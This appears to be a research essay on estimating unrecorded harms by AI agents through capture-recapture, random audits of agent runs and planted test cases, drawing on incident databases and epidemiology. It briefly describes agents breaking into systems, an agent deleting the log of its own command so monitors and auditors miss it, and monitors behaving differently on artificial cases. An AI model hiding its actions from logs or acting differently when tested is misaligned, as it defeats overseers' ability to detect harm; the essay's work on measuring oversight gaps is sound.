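The research files behind the paper show which candidates the curator merged into each record. According to the website of the Agent Incident Registry (2026), people should contact Enkrypt AI before reusing the data, and an open licence will follow. An analyst with access to the files could improve on Chao's formula by keeping only the 81 harms, discarding the channels that copy from others, and comparing two of the rest.

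In an invented example, company disclosures list 30 harms and press reports list 60, with nine in both, for 81 known harms. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives an estimated total of 30 × 60 / 9, or 200. If company announcements prompted the press coverage of three of the nine shared harms, the analyst should set those three aside and add them back at the end, which gives 27 × 57 / 6 + 3, or about 260. If announcements prompted the coverage of seven of the nine, the estimate is about 617.

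The paper mentions no field for whether one source had learned of an event from another, so she would have to read the sources for those nine harms closely. That would take a day and be worth doing. But companies announce many of these events themselves, so she might find that the press had discovered almost none of the nine on its own.

### Three public databases that nobody seems to have matched

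The general databases are larger. Mengesha and colleagues report 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. In May 2024, a third collection, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, had 905 entries, when the AI Incident Database had 657.

Searches in October 2026 found no published study that matched these three collections event by event, and no capture-recapture estimate of AI harms, though they may have missed one. Researchers have used the databases together. *AI for All* (2024), for example, screened 551 incidents from the AI Incident Database and 575 from AIAAIC for those related to diversity and inclusion.

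Matching incidents between databases would be laborious. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC share only six fields: an identifier, a title, a description, the date, and the system's developer and deployer. Each database numbers its incidents separately, so the identifiers don't help. In *AI for All*'s list of AIAAIC's fields, the only date is the year of the incident, which is little help when a large company has several incidents a year.

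*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a method for linking each new report to existing incidents in the AI Incident Database. The same method might find likely matches between two databases, which a person could then check.

Even careful matching wouldn't give two independent sources, because all three collections rely heavily on the news and take incidents directly from one another. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database lists AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 incidents. AIAAIC's public data don't show who submitted an entry, so nobody can count the incidents that went the other way. Smaller trackers also copy incidents, such as the security company PointGuard AI, which names the AI Incident Database among the sources for its list of nearly 80 incidents.

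The 25 submissions affect the estimate more if the overlap is small. If the two databases had 300 incidents in common in May 2024, the simple formula would give 657 × 905 / 300, or about 1,980 incidents, and setting the 25 aside would raise this to about 2,050. With only 100 in common, the estimate would rise from about 5,950 to 7,440.

Agarwal and Nene report that four named submitters had contributed about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Its coverage must therefore partly reflect what those four read, and anyone who reads the same newspapers would tend to find the same cases.

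An analyst also cannot treat the several reports attached to one incident as recaptures. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database had about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, an average of more than four per incident. These reports are not independent, since newspapers follow up each other's stories and a dramatic harm attracts many articles because it is already known.

### A comparison with mandatory reports in California

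Self-driving cars allow a rare outside check on AI incident records. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and penalizes companies that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025.

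The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the DMV recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means they were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together exactly. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for delays in news coverage, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

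The researchers then used each series to sort the months into six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The two series gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers report comparing 85 months, but their stated period has only 74, so the exact figures may need correcting.

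This is good evidence against using the database to track how often self-driving cars crash. It is much weaker evidence of what share of crashes the database contains, because the comparison used monthly counts and did not match individual crashes. The database also covers crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, which the DMV's reports of autonomous testing would not be expected to include.

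Even a fair sample of the collisions would agree poorly with the full list. Suppose there are ten collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, and a database has a 10 per cent chance of recording each one. The expected correlation between the monthly counts is only about 0.47, and the database would be empty in more than a third of months. The real database had no incidents in 54 per cent of months. Under the rules, those months fall in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series is never in that phase, so the two could have agreed in at most 46 per cent of months.

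The actual correlation is well below 0.47, which suggests that the crashes missing from the database are not a random sample. Reporters probably choose the dramatic crashes. This inference depends on invented averages, though. Abraham and colleagues conclude only that statistics from incident databases are not enough on their own and that experts have to interpret them.

The California reports could support a more direct test. A researcher could match every Californian crash in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC to a DMV report, to see what share of the reported crashes each database had found. She could then estimate the total from the overlap between the databases and compare it with the DMV's count. The overlap might be small, because AIAAIC had 86 incidents in the car industry in May 2024 and only some would be Californian tests. I expect the estimate to be far too low, because both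 databases rely on the press. Still, the comparison would be the first measurement of how wrong such an estimate is for AI incidents, though crashes are a different kind of harm from deleted files.

### Records that keep only the first discoverer

Developers' internal records cover events that never reach the press, but many note only who or what reported each incident. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people such as engineers and customers had reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents it studied, and automated monitors the rest. These were faults in running services, not necessarily harms by agents, but a developer could easily record agent harms in the same way.

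*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites the 38.3 per cent as evidence that automated monitoring isn't sufficient, which it supports well. The figure can't support capture-recapture, because each incident has one discoverer, so the overlap between discoverers is necessarily zero.

The overlap between what monitors and people would have caught can't be reconstructed from the percentages. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which monitors reported 617 and people 383. If people would also have noticed 100 of the monitors' incidents, and monitors would have caught 50 of the people's, the overlap is 150. That leaves 517 found only by monitors and 333 found only by people, so the estimated unseen count is 517 × 333 / 150, or about 1,150. If people would have noticed 300 of the monitors' incidents and monitors 100 of the people's, the company's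 log would be identical, but the estimate would be about 220.

False alarms would distort the calculation further. The study found that 11.0 per cent of the incidents monitors detected were false, compared with 6.6 per cent of those people detected.

Public databases may lose overlap for similar reasons. According to the Agent Incident Registry's *Submit an incident* (2026), a new record names the person who submitted it. An analyst would also need the names of everyone who later submitted a duplicate. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage submissions, which probably helps it find new cases, but someone who sees an event already listed has little reason to submit it again.

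Even a log that recorded every discovery of a fault would understate the overlap between what monitors and customers find, because customers never notice a fault that an engineer repairs within minutes. The company could also record how long each fault lasted, and an analyst could then compare only the faults that lasted long enough for both to find.

### What a usable record would hold

A database that could support an estimate would need these items for each harm:

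- an identifier that every source uses for the same event;
- all the sources that recorded it, including those that came later;
- the date of the agent's action, the date of the damage, and the date when each source learned of it;
- whether each source found the event itself or heard of it from another;
- whether a real party was harmed, and how badly.

If each source recorded how it learned of an event, an analyst could tell from the records alone that only OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in.

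An analyst can use the dates of events and reports to judge when the sources are ready to compare. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an event and its report. The curve they fitted implies that half the reports arrive within about 17 days and that a few arrive years late, which raises the average. An analyst who waited six months would have most of the reports but would miss the late ones, which may concern the harms that were hardest to find.

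Other fields already keep records of this kind. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a data set that shows, for each deadly incident, which reporting systems recorded it and how many people died. From these data, it estimates how many incidents no system recorded and how many people died in them, with separate estimates for groups such as periods or regions. It also checks that the underlying systems were active throughout the study, since a system that started late could not have recorded earlier incidents.

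An agent record for capture-recapture could be fairly short, because it needs only enough detail to show that two records describe the same event, such as the affected system and the time of the action. Investigators need more to find the cause of an incident, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. A developer that refused to share an agent's full log might still agree to share the shorter record.

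Regulators will hold some of this information, but the public may not see it. The EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents to national authorities and the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine or publish these reports, and that the new laws in California and New York don't require public disclosure either. A regulator could make the comparison itself, but it would need a second source, because most of its own records would come from developers.

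Insurers could provide incident records separate from developers' own, since a victim may claim for a loss without the developer's knowledge. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers build a shared database from public reports and their customers' private data, although it notes that insurers have often kept such data to themselves for a competitive advantage. It also suggests anonymising and aggregating the data to protect those who report. Capture-recapture could use anonymous records if each kept a coded identifier for the event, but it couldn't use aggregated totals, because an analyst can't tell from two insurers' monthly counts how many incidents both recorded.

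A shared public identifier could make the sources dependent. If a regulator sees a new entry in the common database and opens a file on the event, the two records will match even though the regulator did not find the event independently. Each source would have to log its own cases, with dates, before consulting the shared list.

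## Random audits and planted cases

An analyst can't make newspapers find harms without the help of press releases, and she can't make every harm equally easy for a monitor to catch. But she can add a source of her own and choose at random what it examines. You and colleagues recommend an identifying assumption that is "known to hold by design". If a lottery decides which agent runs people examine, the choice can't depend on what the other sources have found. (A run is one task that an agent carries out from start to finish.)

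### Three estimates from one audit

Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs in a year, and its monitor has flagged 400 harms. For simplicity, assume no run causes more than one harm. Auditors read 5,000 runs chosen at random, or one in 200. They find 10 harms, two of which the monitor had already flagged.

The simplest estimate ignores the monitor. The auditors found harm in 0.2 per cent of the runs they read, and 0.2 per cent of a million is 2,000. The Lincoln-Petersen formula uses the overlap and gives 400 × 10 / 2, which is also 2,000. A third method takes the 400 flagged harms as known and uses the audit only to estimate the rest. Let ψ (the Greek letter psi) be the share of runs that the auditors read, here 0.005. Then

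N = flagged harms + new harms / ψ

The auditors found eight new harms, each of which stands for 200, so the total is 400 + 1,600 = 2,000.

All three estimates hold even if the monitor catches some harms far more often than others, because equal catchability in one source is enough, and the auditors are as likely to draw an inconspicuous harm as a conspicuous one.

The methods differ in how much chance affects them.

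| Method | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 2,000 | 765 to 3,235 |
| Lincoln-Petersen | 2,000 | −473 to 4,473 |
| Flagged harms plus new harms / ψ | 2,000 | 894 to 3,106 |

The Lincoln-Petersen interval is the widest because it rests on two matches, and its lower end is impossible. Chapman's formula doesn't help much. It gives 1,469 harms, with an interval from 245 to 2,694, and the lower end is still impossible because the sources already hold 408.

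The variance of the third estimate is the number of new harms times (1 − ψ) / ψ², or 8 × 0.995 / 0.005² = 318,400. The standard error is the square root of that, 564, so a symmetrical 95% interval extends 1.96 × 564 = 1,106 on either side of the estimate. But a symmetrical interval poorly describes a count as small as eight. Treating the eight as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare events, gives a 95% interval for the total of about 1,090 to 3,550.

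Reading 20,000 runs would roughly halve the interval, to about 550 either side of the estimate. The auditors would have to read almost 140,000 runs to get within 200, or 10 per cent, of the true total.

### The anchor stream design

Epidemiologists use the third method to count infections, and call the random sample an "anchor stream". Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, describe a retirement community that offers its residents voluntary tests on Monday mornings. People who feel ill or at risk are more likely to come, so the share who test positive says little about the whole community. After the session closes, the staff test a small random sample of all the residents. The design has four conditions, which for agent runs would be these:

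- The auditors draw their sample after the other sources have closed their records.
- They can link each run they read to the flags on it, and they record harmless runs as well as harmful ones.
- Almost no run in the sample is unreadable, for example because a customer forbids access to its logs.
- They judge every run correctly.

The first condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose the developer adds the auditors' eight new harms to the monitor's records before the calculation. The monitor then has 408 harms, including all 10 that the audit found. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 408 × 10 / 10, or 408. The third method also gives 408, because every harm the audit found is now in the monitor's records. The estimate from the audit alone is still 2,000.

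*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses a random audit to estimate the number of breast cancer recurrences among 1,029 patients in the Atlanta area. Hospitals had reported some recurrences to a state programme, and reviewers had confirmed most of those reports from medical records. In May 2022 the researchers drew 200 patients at random, and reviewers read their records too. They found 31 recurrences, 12 of which were already on the confirmed list. The list had another 52 among patients outside the sample.

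The list contained 64 recurrences. Of the 200 sampled patients, 188 were not among those 64, and 19 of the 188 (10.1 per cent) had had a recurrence. Applying that rate to all 965 patients not among the 64 gives about 97.5 more recurrences, for an estimated total of 161.5.

| Method | Estimated recurrences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 159.5 | 113.1 to 205.9 |
| Chapman's formula | 159.0 | 119.7 to 263.0 |
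| Anchor stream | 161.5 | 130.1 to 203.5 |

The hospitals' reports contained only about 40 per cent of the recurrences, but including them made the interval about a fifth narrower than the one from the sample alone. Simulations in the same paper show a similar gain. In a population of 10,000 with 1,000 cases, a voluntary programme tested half of the people with symptoms and a fifth of the others, and a random sample covered 1,000 people. Over 10,000 repetitions, the anchor stream method, the sample alone and Chapman's formula all gave averages within three of the true 1,000. Their typical errors were 73, 91 and 125 cases, respectively.

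A random audit also works when several sources of reports depend on one another. The analyst can merge reports from the monitor, users, the press and any register into one list of flagged agent harms. Referrals between sources made the two-source estimates unreliable, but they do not bias this estimate, provided that they happened before the audit.

The second concerns false alarms. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the number of flags by the share that are genuine, and estimates that share from the flagged cases that fall in the random sample. If a quarter of the 400 flags were false, the total in the invented example would be 300 + 1,600 = 1,900. But the audit contained only two flagged harms, far too few to estimate that share, so the developer should check all 400 flags.

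An audit also gives some information about damage, which a count of events does not. Lyles and colleagues show how to estimate an average over all cases by combining the average among cases already known with the average among new cases in the sample. Suppose the 400 flagged harms cost 10,000 dollars each on average and the eight new ones cost 1,000 each. The flagged harms then cost 4 million dollars and the estimated 1,600 unflagged ones cost 1.6 million, for a total of 5.6 million. Applying the flagged average to all 2,000 harms would give 20 million. This method is much better than guessing, but a single large loss in the sample can change the estimate greatly. If one of the eight had been a million-dollar theft, the estimate would have been about 205 million.

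### When harms are rare

A random audit wastes most of its effort on harmless runs. If one run in 100,000 does harm, the million runs contain 10 harms, and an audit of 5,000 would find 0.05 of them on average. About 95 in 100 such audits would find nothing. An audit that found one harm would give an estimate of 200, which is 20 times the true number.

An audit that finds nothing doesn't show that harms are rare, either. If there were 600 harms in the million runs, an audit of 5,000 would miss them all about one time in twenty, so the analyst could conclude only that there were probably fewer than 600. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 10 harms, the auditors would have to read about 260,000 runs. At five minutes a run, that is about 12 years' work for one person.

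The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 were almost as rare, at six in 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500. If the company had read 5,000 of those runs at random instead of searching them all, it would have had about an 80 per cent chance of missing all six. A search aimed at a known kind of harm is far better at finding cases, but it doesn't show how many it missed. A random audit of the runs that the search cleared would help estimate that number, though not very precisely. If auditors reread 5,000 of them and found nothing, there could still be about 80 undetected break-ins.

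### Sampling risky runs more often

Analysts usually handle rare events by sampling unevenly and correcting for it afterwards. They divide the runs into groups, or strata, read a random sample from each, and weight each harm they find by the number of runs in its group divided by the number they read from that group. Doerfler and colleagues note that an anchor stream can work this way, with a separate total for each group.

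Suppose the agent could change data on outside systems in 50,000 of the million runs, and the analyst calls these runs risky. She reads 2,500 of them, or one in 20, and 2,500 of the other 950,000, or one in 380.

| | Runs | Runs read | Harms found | Weight | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 50,000 | 2,500 | 81 | 20 | 1,620 |
| Ordinary | 950,000 | 2,500 | 1 | 380 | 380 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 82 | | 2,000 |

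Without the weights, 82 harms in 5,000 runs would imply 16,400 in a million, a large overestimate. With them, the interval is 1,183 to 2,817, about a third narrower than the interval from a plain random audit of the same size.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the single harm found in the ordinary group. The estimated total would have been 1,620 if the auditors had found none there, and 2,380 if they had found two. Shifting more of the audit to risky runs would increase this uncertainty. With 4,000 risky runs and 1,000 ordinary ones, each harm found in the ordinary group would add 950 to the estimate, and the interval would be nearly as wide as for a plain audit.

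Skipping the ordinary runs altogether assumes that they contain no harms. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching public spending on medicines, which someone sorting runs by task might well have called ordinary. As long as every run has some chance of being drawn, the weights keep the estimate correct, and poor sorting only makes the interval wider.

The third method is a form of weighted sampling. The developer has checked every flagged run, so each harm found there has a weight of one, while each new harm has a weight of 200. A developer could also use its monitor's suspicion scores to divide runs into several groups, then read all of the most suspicious runs and a small share of the least suspicious.

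### Harms that the auditors miss

Random choice makes the selection of runs independent, but auditors can still miss harms in the runs they read. Suppose again that there are 2,000 harms and the monitor has flagged 400. The next table shows the average result of each of the three methods if the auditors are perfect, if they overlook half of all harms at random, and if they overlook half of the harms that the monitor missed.

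| What the auditors miss | Harms found | Already flagged | Audit alone | Lincoln-Petersen | Flagged plus new / ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Half of all harms | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Half of the harms the monitor missed | 6 | 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

In the second row, the Lincoln-Petersen formula is the only one that survives. Careless auditors reduce the overlap and the number of harms they find in the same proportion, so the errors cancel. This is a good reason to calculate it even though its interval is so wide. (If the auditors can see the monitor's flags, they won't overlook the flagged harms, and the advantage disappears.)

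The third row is the more likely case for agents. If an agent deletes the record of a command, neither the monitor nor an auditor reading the log afterwards will see the command. The auditors and the monitor then miss the same harms, so their detections are dependent even though the audits were chosen at random. All three methods estimate 1,200, but their agreement is no evidence that the total is right.

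Reviewers who follow the same written rules can still disagree about ordinary cases. In the Atlanta study, 15 patients in the random sample were on the list of confirmed recurrences, but a second group of reviewers, following the same protocol as the first, judged that three of them had not had one. Doerfler and colleagues counted the three as non-cases. Either group could have been wrong. If the second group was wrong, and also missed a fifth of the recurrences that nobody had reported, the estimated total would be about 190 instead of 161.5.

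False alarms by auditors would also be serious, because there are so many harmless runs. If auditors wrongly saw harm in one harmless run in 1,000, they would report about five false harms alongside the 10 real ones, and the estimate from the audit alone would be 3,000. A second person could remove the false alarms by rechecking only the 15 reported runs, but finding the missed harms would mean rereading the other 4,985.

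Statisticians can correct for both kinds of error if they know how often each occurs. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) extends the anchor stream design to imperfect tests, using the error rates specified by the test's manufacturer. Nobody publishes such rates for people who read agent logs, so a developer would have to measure them.

One way to estimate how many harms an audit misses is to investigate some of the sampled runs more thoroughly, by examining the systems the agent touched and asking their owners whether anything went wrong. But thorough checks are expensive, and even if 2,000 harms in the million runs had left no trace in the logs, 500 checks would be expected to find only one of them. Another way is to give the auditors artificial harms whose number the tester knows.

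### Mills's planted faults

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for software in 1972. As Pfleeger (1998) describes it in *Software Quality*, one member of a test team secretly puts a known number of faults into a program, and the others look for as many faults as they can. If they find 70 of 100 planted faults, they have probably also found about 70 per cent of the real ones.

Let K be the number planted, k the number of those that the testers find, and n the number of real faults they find. If the testers find both kinds equally well, the real total is

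N = n × K / k

This is capture-recapture with the planted faults as the marked fish. If testers find k of the K planted faults and n others, the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives an estimate of K × (n + k) / k faults in the whole program. Subtracting the K planted faults leaves an estimated n × K / k real ones.

Suppose a tester plants 50 faults and the team finds 40 of them, along with 20 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the estimated total is 20 × 50 / 40, or 25 real faults, of which an estimated five remain undiscovered. Even then, chance would make the estimated total wrong by about six faults either way.

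Unlike a random audit, planting cases works equally well however rare real harms are. A tester who would have to read 100,000 runs to expect one real harm can create 50 artificial ones in an afternoon, in a closed test system where they damage nobody. She can use them to test a monitor without reading any real runs herself. Afterwards she has to remove the planted cases from every source, or they will become false reports.

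Pfleeger also explains how planted faults help interpret a search that finds no real ones. If the testers find all 10 planted faults and no real ones, the confidence that the program has no faults is 10/11, or 91 per cent. Reaching 98 per cent would take 49 planted faults. The 91 per cent means that if the program had one real fault, as easy to find as the planted ones, the testers would have only a 1 in 11 chance of finding all the planted ones first. Pfleeger calls this confidence the probability that the software is free of faults, but that probability also depends on what was known about the program beforehand.

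### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The estimate depends on the assumption that testers find planted and real faults equally well. Pfleeger points out that nobody knows a program's typical faults before finding them, so planting representative ones is difficult. A person inventing a fault may think first of the mistakes that a tester would also think of. In the example, the testers found 80 per cent of the planted faults. If they found only 40 per cent of the real ones, the 20 real faults they found came from a total of 50, not 25, and 30 remain instead of five.

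| Share of planted faults found | Share of real faults found | Real faults found | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 40% | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 25 | 50 |

In general, the estimate is the true total times the testers' success rate on real faults, divided by their success rate on planted ones. The analyst can't tell from the counts which row applies. The first two rows look identical, and planting more faults would not distinguish them.

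The few experiments on this don't support the usual worry that planted faults are too easy to detect. Andrews compared planted and real faults in several programs and reported that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, as in the last row. Faults made by mutation operators, rules that automatically make small changes to code, were similar to real faults. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* planted one error in each of 408 versions of 17 programs that different programmers had written for the same task. Both the planted errors and the programmers' own errors varied greatly in how long they took to cause a failure.

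This suggests that planted faults can cover the same range of difficulty as real ones, at least in programs. A particular set of planted cases may still have the wrong mixture of easy and hard ones, and a set that matches real cases on average may not match them for each kind. Harms by agents also differ from errors in code, because an agent may hide what it did.

*Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) specifies that testers should not know about the planted faults. Auditors who expect a test may read more carefully than usual, and a monitor built on a language model might react to signs that a case is artificial. Either would make the success rate higher on planted cases than on real ones, so the estimated total would be too low.

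Pfleeger suggests making planted faults more realistic by basing them on records of past projects. But records of agent harms contain only harms that somebody found, so copies of them would mostly be conspicuous, and auditors would easily find them. She also suggests replacing the planted faults with two separate test groups, which is ordinary capture-recapture and requires the groups to be independent.

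Planted cases would be better based on harms that a random audit found and every other source missed. Suppose the developer builds 50 cases from the eight such harms in the invented example and mixes them into the logs that auditors read, and the auditors find 40. If they find real unflagged harms at the same rate, the audited logs contained 10 of them, and the estimated total is 400 + 10 / 0.005 = 2,400. If they find only 40 per cent of real unflagged harms, the logs contained 20, and the estimated total is 4,400.

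An auditor was still able to see all eight of these harms. A harm that leaves nothing in the log can't serve as a model until someone discovers it another way, such as through a victim's own investigation. The developer could also plant artificial harms of this kind, but the auditors would find none of them. The estimate would then depend entirely on the developer's guess about how many real harms leave nothing in the log.
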